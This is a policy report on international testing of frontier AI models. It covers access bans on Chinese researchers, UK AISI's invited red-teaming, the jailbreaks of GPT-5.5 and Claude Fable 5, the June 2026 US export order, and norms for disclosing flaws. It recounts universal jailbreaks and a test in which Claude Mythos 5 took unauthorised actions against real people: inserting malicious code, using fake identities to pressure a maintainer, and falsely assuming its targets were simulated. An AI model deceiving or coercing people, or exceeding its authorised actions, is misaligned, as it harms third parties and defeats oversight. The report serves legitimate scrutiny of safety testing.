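A researcher in Shanghai who wants to test GPT-5.2 or Claude needs access to a service that does not accept customers in mainland China, whereas an American can download DeepSeek. OpenAI leaves China off its list of supported countries, and in July 2024 it began blocking Chinese traffic to its API. Google doesn't offer its Gemini API in mainland China either. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban to companies that are more than half owned by Chinese firms, wherever they operate. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma are exceptions because anyone can download their weights.

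The companies' rules on testing are a further obstacle. OpenAI's terms forbid users to bypass its safety measures, and Anthropic's usage policy forbids jailbreaking without the company's permission. These rules apply to everyone, but a researcher in a supported country can ask for permission as a legitimate customer.

The studies disclose little about how the teams got around the regional bans. Both Shanghai reports list the exact versions of the closed American models, but their model descriptions don't name the accounts or services the laboratory used. A Chinese team could, for example, use a co-author's account abroad, a cloud company that offers the model, or a reseller.

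How a team gets access to a model affects how far readers can trust the results. A reseller could substitute a cheaper model or add its own filter, and the published attack success rate would then describe the reseller's service rather than the original model. Disclosing the access route would let readers judge that risk, but the team might then lose its access.

*ForesightSafety Bench* includes GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Grok 4 in its tests of agents and robots, but neither of its two sets of jailbreak results includes an OpenAI or xAI model. Fear of losing access might also explain this gap, since OpenAI closes accounts over jailbreaks, as the China Media Project's group found. That is a guess, and cost or timing could explain the gap just as well.

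The regional bans evidently have not stopped Chinese institutions from testing American models, but they may discourage those institutions from reporting what they find, because a detailed report to OpenAI or Anthropic could reveal an account that the company would then close.

### China's testing institutions

China has no single equivalent of CAISI or UK AISI. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in early 2025 as a network of existing organizations, including Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The members do the testing, while the association mainly represents them abroad. It is not known to have published a test of an American model under its own name.

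Another member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), is a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. It has run safety tests since 2024, mainly on Chinese models. An American company might hesitate to discuss an unfixed flaw with CAICT because the ministry collects reports of software flaws under Chinese law.

Concordia AI describes itself as an independent social enterprise and publishes much of its work in English, including the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026 it reported that protections against misuse were improving but that safety on loss-of-control risks had stagnated. After launching a new version of its monitoring platform in July, it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold, though some of that rise may come from changes to the platform.

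None of these institutions is known to have a regular procedure for reporting flaws to foreign developers. This matters mainly when a team finds something new. Most of their results don't require private notice, such as the finding that well-known jailbreaks work on an old version of Google's Gemini.

### A weakness reported to the developers

The one clear statement of disclosure comes from *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in March 2026. The paper describes a weakness that affected every model tested, including leading American ones. Its lead author works at Deakin University in Australia and its corresponding author at Fudan, and others are based in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. Two Chinese state programmes paid for part of the work.

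Wu and colleagues are based in several countries, so it would be misleading to call their work simply a Chinese attack on American models. It is also unclear which country's rules on reporting flaws would apply. Their locations may have made access easier, since a researcher in Australia can open an OpenAI or Anthropic account in the ordinary way. They say they collected some examples through the companies' public web interfaces, and they report the cost of their API calls.

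They also say they told the companies whose models they tested, withheld material that could cause direct harm, and removed or shortened dangerous parts of the examples they released. This is more than Cisco, FAR.AI or CAISI is known to have done before publishing on DeepSeek. In the statement, they don't say when they told the companies, how long the companies had to respond, or what the companies replied.

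The researchers keep a public repository of affected models, which has grown to 62 models and accepts cases from outsiders. It includes Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, all released after the paper first appeared. If Anthropic was among the companies notified, it evidently did not eliminate the weakness from these later models.

A running list is useful to customers, and it keeps a developer from considering the problem settled after one private report. But each new entry also shows attackers that a recently released model is vulnerable. In their statement, the researchers do not say whether they notify the developer before publishing an entry. Coordinated disclosure would require a separate notice for every new model, with a short deadline, because a warning about an earlier version gives the developer no time to protect the current one.

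The ethics statement in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* says that the agents had no access to real systems and that the paper limits the examples it shows, but it does not mention telling developers about the results. Jia and colleagues released their code and data publicly. That seems reasonable for simulated office tasks, which help an attacker far less than a new jailbreak would, though the developers could have used the records of their own models' failures.

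OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not known to have replied publicly to any of these evaluations.

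## UK government testing of American models by agreement

UK AISI is the main foreign tester that American developers invite. OpenAI and Anthropic show it how their filters work and switch some of them off for its tests. Testers who attack a hosted model uninvited, as FAR.AI did with V4 Pro, can't see how its filters work. The arrangement with UK AISI is voluntary, and events in September 2026 showed that it also depends on the White House.

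### What each side gets

UK AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of the work on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) list what the companies provided.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | Prototypes | Prototypes and several early versions |
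| Models with safeguards removed | Versions with certain guardrails removed | A range from completely unprotected to fully protected |
| Internal documents | Policy on biological misuse, details of safeguard design | Safeguard design, known weaknesses, specific prohibited requests |
| A view of the monitoring | The written reasoning of its safety monitors | The scores its filters gave |
| Contact | Roughly weekly meetings | Daily contact at critical times |

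OpenAI also turned off its system for banning accounts, which would otherwise have blocked the testers. With this kind of access, testers can measure what information an unprotected model can provide, then add safeguards one at a time to see which ones an attack defeats.

CAISI had similar access to Anthropic's systems, and Anthropic does not say which findings came from which government. Both governments tested the company's constitutional classifiers, the filters that screen for jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release. After government testers found one universal jailbreak, Anthropic redesigned the safeguard instead of just blocking that attack.

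UK AISI has published little about what it agrees to in return. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives the work two purposes, informing governments about AI's risks and helping developers secure their systems. It does not mention whether a company may read a report before publication, ask for changes or delay its release. Both companies signed memoranda of understanding with the British government in 2025, but these are broad statements of cooperation without legal force.

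UK AISI's statement is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings, so the public learned about the weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards mainly from OpenAI.

### GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent

In May 2025, UK AISI began looking for universal jailbreaks that would defeat OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. It had no definitive evidence that GPT-5's reasoning version could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but activated its strongest biological and chemical safeguards as a precaution.

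UK AISI attacked a prototype in rounds, and OpenAI strengthened it between them. The testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI dealt with some by changing the product, some by correcting how it enforced its policies, and some by retraining its filters. It also fixed a set of configuration faults that had let harmful content through without setting off moderation.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent that summer went much faster than the British work on jailbreaks, which took about three months and had no clear end because testers could always try another attack. CAISI found two software flaws and combined them with agent hijacking in an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, the attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

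According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks were still possible at the end of testing, but finding one required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many alerts that OpenAI would probably have banned ordinary users before they found one.

That is plausible but hard to check, because OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the work and did not say how many of the reported weaknesses it had fully fixed. The testers worked with account bans switched off, so the claim that bans would stop an attacker is an inference from the number of alarms.

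### Six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5

In 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyber misuse. The Decoder reported that UK AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including multi-step tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration issue prevented UK AISI from verifying how well the final version worked.

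The test therefore showed that the original safeguards failed, but not that the repairs worked. OpenAI and UK AISI could have found out whether they did by correcting the configuration and repeating the attack.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI supplied the malicious requests. This hardly matters because the jailbreak worked on all of them, and choosing requests that were easier to refuse could not have hidden that failure. If the jailbreak had worked on only a few, readers would need to know how OpenAI chose the requests.

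Six hours is long by the standards of earlier models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that the institute could jailbreak every frontier model it tested, though for some the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. This 42-fold increase is probably the one UK AISI described as a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

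The improvement depended on where developers had put their effort. Davies reported that jailbreaks took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks, so developers cannot expect safeguards to improve just because their models become more capable.

If UK AISI had the same kind of inside access to GPT-5.5 as to GPT-5, an outsider would probably need more than six hours to develop a jailbreak. But if the jailbreak then spread, as the one for DeepSeek's V3.2 did, others could use it without repeating that work until OpenAI blocked it.

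### When a test reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Responsibility was divided from the start. In its *Incident Report*, UK AISI accepts that it partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. The AI Incident Database's *AI Security Institute (United Kingdom)* lists the institute as the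 "deployer", the party that ran the agents.

The maintainer had no agreement with either organisation. UK AISI handled communication with outsiders. Before going public, it notified GitHub, which hosted the software project. The two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and informed the users the model had contacted. UK AISI also contacted other affected parties and planned an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

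These steps were sensible, but UK AISI decided on them after the fact. UK AISI and the companies do not appear to have published terms specifying who must warn outsiders, how quickly, or who pays for damage. Someone in a third country who had lost money would have had to work out whether to seek compensation from a British government body, an American company or both.

The warning to OpenAI was slow. UK AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but OpenAI (2026) says it learned of the activity on 3 August, one day before the public did. Two of the 19 unauthorised actions involved OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and an earlier warning could have helped the company check on other testers using the same model. One of them, the security company Irregular, told OpenAI on 29 July that a misconfigured test had given OpenAI models internet access, and that one had broken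 into a real website.

OpenAI published its own account on the same day as UK AISI and promised to review how it arranges tests with outside parties, including internet access, monitoring and incident reporting. Anthropic paused some of its external cyber evaluations.

Fuller accounts followed in October, when Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5 alongside a separate UK AISI report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). UK AISI had found unauthorised actions in ten of its 122 test runs, one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which is consistent with Anthropic's count of nine with Mythos 5.

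UK AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models had similar problems to a lesser degree. Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

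Readers could compare the tester's account with the developer's because the two were published side by side. Neither organisation was neutral, since UK AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so the METR review could be more valuable.

### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic did not let UK AISI test its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, before releasing it in September 2026. A request from the US government explains this better than the July incident does. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them.

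Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a senior official's reason for putting US review first: "Because they’re American companies". The official said this order was the administration's policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had announced that only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. That restriction alone cannot explain why US review now comes first. As Ticong points out, Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to American organisations, and UK AISI had still tested it.

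The timing affected several models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) says that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). That aim is reasonable for models that can find security flaws, but if the American review lasts until release day, British testers lose the period when their findings could most easily change the product.

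Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision on Mythos 5.1 raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. The Trump administration soon dropped its request for the restriction, according to an 11 October Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

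UK AISI has continued to test OpenAI's models. It is unclear whether Anthropic has given it early access to a new model since October.

### How independent is an invited tester?

UK AISI needs a developer's cooperation to test its next model, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful about embarrassing results. A researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can publish such results and keep testing without the developer's help.

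UK AISI's published record suggests that it is willing to report unfavourable findings about the companies' models. It reported that one jailbreak defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every request. In September 2026, its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that the new OpenAI model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier models. UK AISI ran that test before the model's public release and published its own technical report, an improvement on 2025, when it left the details to the companies. It did the same in December with *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), again with the safeguards disabled.

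Outsiders still cannot tell which findings UK AISI left out of its reports, or whether a company asked it to omit them. It would help if UK AISI published the standard terms of its agreements, particularly any right a developer has to review a report and any limit on how long the developer can delay publication. UK AISI could disclose these terms without revealing a jailbreak or a safeguard's design.

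The access has been worth some loss of independence. Without that access, UK AISI could not have tested safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic were still building, and some of the weaknesses it found would have been much harder to find from outside. That loss would be too great if invited testers were the only outside testers, because a developer could then end outside scrutiny by withdrawing the invitation.

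### The international network and China

UK AISI also tests models with other governments' institutes. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

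The network's first three joint exercises were mainly meant to check whether different institutes would get the same results from the same test. In 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 for its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its command of several languages. In early 2025, the network tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including Mandarin. That summer, it tested whether AI agents would leak private information, assist fraud or carry out cyberattacks.

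Anyone could download the models in the first two exercises, so the institutes did not need the kind of access that OpenAI and Anthropic give UK AISI. The exercises are useful for comparing attack success rates across languages and judges, but they do little to find new weaknesses in closed models before release.

China was not a founding member, and there is no public sign that it has joined. It signed the declaration at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit but did not back the summit's plan for testing models before release. Including Chinese institutes in a joint test of an open-weight model would be technically easy, because nobody would have to share secrets and Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses UK AISI's testing toolkit.

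No Chinese developer has publicly accepted anything like UK AISI's arrangement with the American companies. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment from a Chinese consultancy. Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit. Under these, companies should consider outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, which for Z.ai is the Chinese government. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights, but apparently without special access.

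For open-weight models, such an arrangement would be most useful before the weights are released. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would have been a good opportunity to invite a foreign institute to test the model.

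## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, after officials heard that researchers had jailbroken one of them. The researchers worked for Amazon, an American company like Anthropic, so only the government's response affected other countries. The order restricted access by nationality and cut off everyone abroad, including allied governments' safety testers.

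Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for the public, so it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations for defensive work under the Project Glasswing programme. Fable 5 was the public version, with filters meant to block requests to find or exploit software flaws.

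### From launch to shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign person's access, and Anthropic shuts both models down worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved US organisations and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5 |
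| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide |

A source close to Anthropic said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the company had told officials about the release of Fable 5 several times and they had not objected. A person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government had helped to test the model and had approved its release.

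Amazon's researchers bypassed the safeguards within two days of the launch and promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*. Jassy then mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They referred him to Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy reportedly stressed that he was worried about every company's frontier models. Axios' sources instead say that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share its report. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

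The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An administration official told Axios that the government had spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable 5, and that "Dario refused". The Economist's *Australia locked out of Anthropic's most advanced AI models* pointed out that Anthropic's account did not mention a refusal.

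Even by the official's account, Anthropic had less than a day to respond. The written order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut out Americans too. The programmer Simon Willison, who was running a script to detect when Fable 5 became unavailable, lost access at 9:59 pm.

### What the jailbreak achieved

Amazon's researchers tested the models on open-source programs with published flaws and on new programs in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 identified a number of the flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, described only the discovery of a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic disclosed the exploit code eighteen days later in a fuller account,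 *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

By then Anthropic had tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. An attacker could therefore have got the same help from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw.

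Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and it did not publish the number of attempts or the success rates. A bigger weakness in its argument is that the tasks were easy. A task that every model can solve cannot show what the strongest model would do on a harder one. Officials had more reason to worry about Fable 5 helping with flaws that only a model of its class could find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability and only got through requests in the filters' "safety margin", which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. That may well be right, but the company does not describe testing the technique on harder targets. The government is not known to have published any technical findings.

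Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read Amazon's report while the order was in force. She co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She argued in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders need every day, and that this was not a bypass. Turning the model's answers into working test scripts had also taken several manual steps. Anthropic chose her to read the report, but she told *The Atlantic*, in an interview quoted by Willison (2026), that the company was not paying her.

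By the usual definition, the technique was still a jailbreak, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block that help. Moussouris's argument is stronger as a criticism of what Anthropic had chosen to block. More than 80 security executives and experts supported her in an open letter, though she said they had not read the report.

### The fix and CAISI's check

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company says that government researchers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose failure had prompted the order, and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong".

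Anthropic is the only public source for this, since CAISI is not known to have published its assessment. The Economist reported in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports. Any such instruction was either partial or short-lived, because CAISI published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July.

The fix weakened the model for defenders, as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The filter sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own comparison. Someone who tries Amazon's technique on Fable 5 today may therefore get much the same help from Opus 4.8. The new filter did more to restore confidence in Fable 5's safeguards than to hinder attackers.

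### What worried the government

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Amodei cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. It did not mention cybersecurity or Jassy's warning, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. An administration official told Axios that no other model was a national security threat, because none passed the bar that Mythos had set. That would explain why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models persuaded so few people in Washington.

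Their unease began before the jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary, *The Washington Post* reported that the agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecommunications company's access after the government asked.

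The White House also reportedly suspected that Chinese users had accessed Mythos. It was unclear what evidence officials had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said they had never raised the matter with the company, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

The administration also had a political quarrel with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Economist suggested that the export controls were mainly a convenient way to target the company. Commerce lifted them quickly after a technical fix, which is some evidence against this. A simpler explanation is that officials already distrusted Anthropic and took a minor jailbreak as confirmation that they were right to.

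### How an export law reaches people inside the country

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security notes. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before sending the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

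The order cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation covering exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

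The order reached people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as having exported it to that person's country. For example, giving controlled source code to a Canadian researcher working at a California university on a temporary visa is legally the same as sending it to Canada. For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The phrase "foreign national", which Anthropic and most reporters used, is slightly too broad because it would include a Canadian with a green card.

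The order's weak point is the word "release", because someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers but never sees its weights, code or design. Commerce had long held that remote use of software is not an export, and three of its advisory opinions to that effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on its website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, and the bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

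Commerce could answer that access lets a foreign company distill a model, copying its abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters that the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that computers run, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same logic, a chatbot's answers should not count as a release merely because someone could train another model on them.

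The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised a different argument, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if someone needed it to develop a controlled item. That would avoid the problem of release, but Lutnick's letter named the models rather than their answers. Writing in Lawfare before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the government's likely legal framework "facially plausible". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told *Fortune* that it stood on "very shaky legal ground".

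The second legal ground has a separate problem because it concerns particular countries, while the order covered people from all over the world. Mayer Brown grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about hostile intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

The order was probably easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom handle the model's weights, and hardest to justify for foreign customers and testers, who see only the model's answers.

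On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what technical tests the order was based on, whether other models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had followed the public notice process that the 2018 act requires. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on whether they were lawful.

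### Who lost access

For two weeks, nationality made little practical difference because Anthropic had blocked everyone's access. That changed on 26 June with Lutnick's second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter allowed listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could lawfully use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

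Helen Toner of Georgetown University told The Economist that such an order could not last, because American AI companies employ so many foreigners that it would stop their research. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a customer might break the rules even if no foreigner logged in to Claude. An internal tool could automatically pass a foreign contractor's request to Fable 5, particularly if it was set to use the newest model.

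Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. A source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Australia, Canada and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States, had no exemption either.

UK AISI lost access. It had tested both models before their release, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Economist reported that the order had locked the institute out, while the minister said only that the models were unavailable worldwide. The 26 June exception did not restore its access, since Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations. UK AISI no longer needed a licence from 30 June, and it had Mythos 5 again by 25 July, when it began the tests in which the model acted against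 real people, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). The lockout therefore lasted between eighteen days and six weeks.

The order came at a bad time for outside testing because Anthropic was rebuilding the safeguard that had failed. The foreign institute that knew Anthropic's safeguards best could not lawfully attack the new version without a licence, though CAISI could and did. Independent researchers in Toronto or Berlin could check Amazon's finding, and Anthropic's claim that it was minor, only by trying the same tasks on other models.

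Other foreign users waited longer. Australians got Fable 5 back in July but not Mythos 5, according to Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI but not Mythos*. The European Union's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks. By then Anthropic had released its successor, Mythos 5.1. In October, after the White House reversed its position on British testing, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

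A rule based on nationality was also poorly suited to the flaw, because the jailbreak would have worked as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Anthropic already barred users in China, and those who got around that ban would have had little trouble passing a nationality check. A former FBI official told The Economist that hackers can buy American identities on the black market. If Anthropic had been able to do exactly what the order required, every American and anyone posing as one could still have used the jailbreak. Only the worldwide shutdown, which the order did not require, prevented everyone from using it.

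### What Anthropic promised in return

In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Four days later, Anthropic published its commitments:

- **Early access.** US agencies will get models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security before broad release, together with their safeguards and Anthropic staff to help with the testing.
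- **Information.** When Anthropic learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will notify the government, share the new safeguards for testing, and supply its threat reports before publishing them.
- **Research.** Anthropic will set up teams for joint work on government priorities and provide computing power.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and its competitors towards voluntary rules on security and testing.

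Anthropic had already been letting US agencies test models before release for nearly two years. The promise to share information matters most to foreign researchers, because anyone in London or Shanghai who sends Anthropic a serious jailbreak should now expect US officials to hear about it, possibly before the finder's own government does. Anthropic does not say whether it would pass on the finder's name or what makes a jailbreak "significant", though it has begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. None of the four commitments offers the same to UK AISI or any other foreign body.

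Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements if circumstances changed (Washington Examiner, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). The law firm Spencer Fane therefore called its analysis *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, but said that this should not become the long-term default. One person familiar with the Fable order had described it to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

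### Going to the government before there is a fix

Coordinated disclosure requires telling the developer first and allowing time for a fix. Amazon told Anthropic before it told the government, but it did not allow that time. Jassy spoke to Bessent two days after the launch, and the product was unavailable a day later.

Reasonable arguments support what Amazon did. A developer that has just launched a model is poorly placed to judge how serious its flaws are, and in FAR.AI's experience, developers dispute severity. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. Most of the people at risk from a hacking tool are also not the developer's customers. There is also precedent for telling officials early, since CERT/CC may give its government sponsors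 early notice of ordinary software flaws.

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the trade lawyer Loveless (2026) adds that the government should stop the export first, as a precaution, and judge the technical merits later. This argument has some force for a closed model, because the developer can switch the model back on after a false alarm, but nobody can take back an exploit once a foreign intelligence service has it.

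Amodei had also asked for something like this power in a blog post that month, writing that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas, one of them cybersecurity. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) observes that Amazon's report was arguably such an assessment. But Amodei had also asked for protection against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The administration was fighting the company in court when it issued the order, and it did so without publishing criteria or holding a hearing.

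The main objection is to the threshold for withdrawing a model. UK AISI has jailbroken every frontier model it tested, so if one narrow jailbreak is enough, the government can withdraw any model it likes. The outcome then depends on who reports a flaw and to whom. In the Lords debate, one peer said that UK AISI had found ways around the two models' safeguards before launch, including ways to extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister neither confirmed nor denied it. If the peer was right, the launch went ahead even though British testers had reported, through the agreed channel, findings arguably more alarming than the one that led to the worldwide shutdown. That finding concerned ordinary debugging work and reached a cabinet secretary by telephone.

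That sets a tempting precedent for anyone who wants a competitor's model off the market. Amazon is unlikely to have had that motive, because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. At least five other companies also called officials, but their names and interests have not been disclosed.

Foreign researchers have the opposite incentive, because a tester abroad who reports a serious flaw to the US government may lose access to the model. Since Anthropic's commitments of 30 June, a report to the company could have the same result. Some researchers will keep quiet or publish without telling anyone first. Developers have reason to block more harmless work than necessary and to be more selective about whom they invite to test.

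A finder who fears that a developer will fail to act on a dangerous flaw could report it to the developer and CAISI on the same day. CAISI could then test the technique on difficult targets and compare the results with what other available models can do. Both sides' accounts of Fable 5 lack this evidence. Meanwhile, the developer could widen its filters for all users and accept more false alarms for a few days. Anthropic's eventual fix was much the same and did not require knowing users' nationalities.

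## Chinese and American law on sending flaw reports abroad

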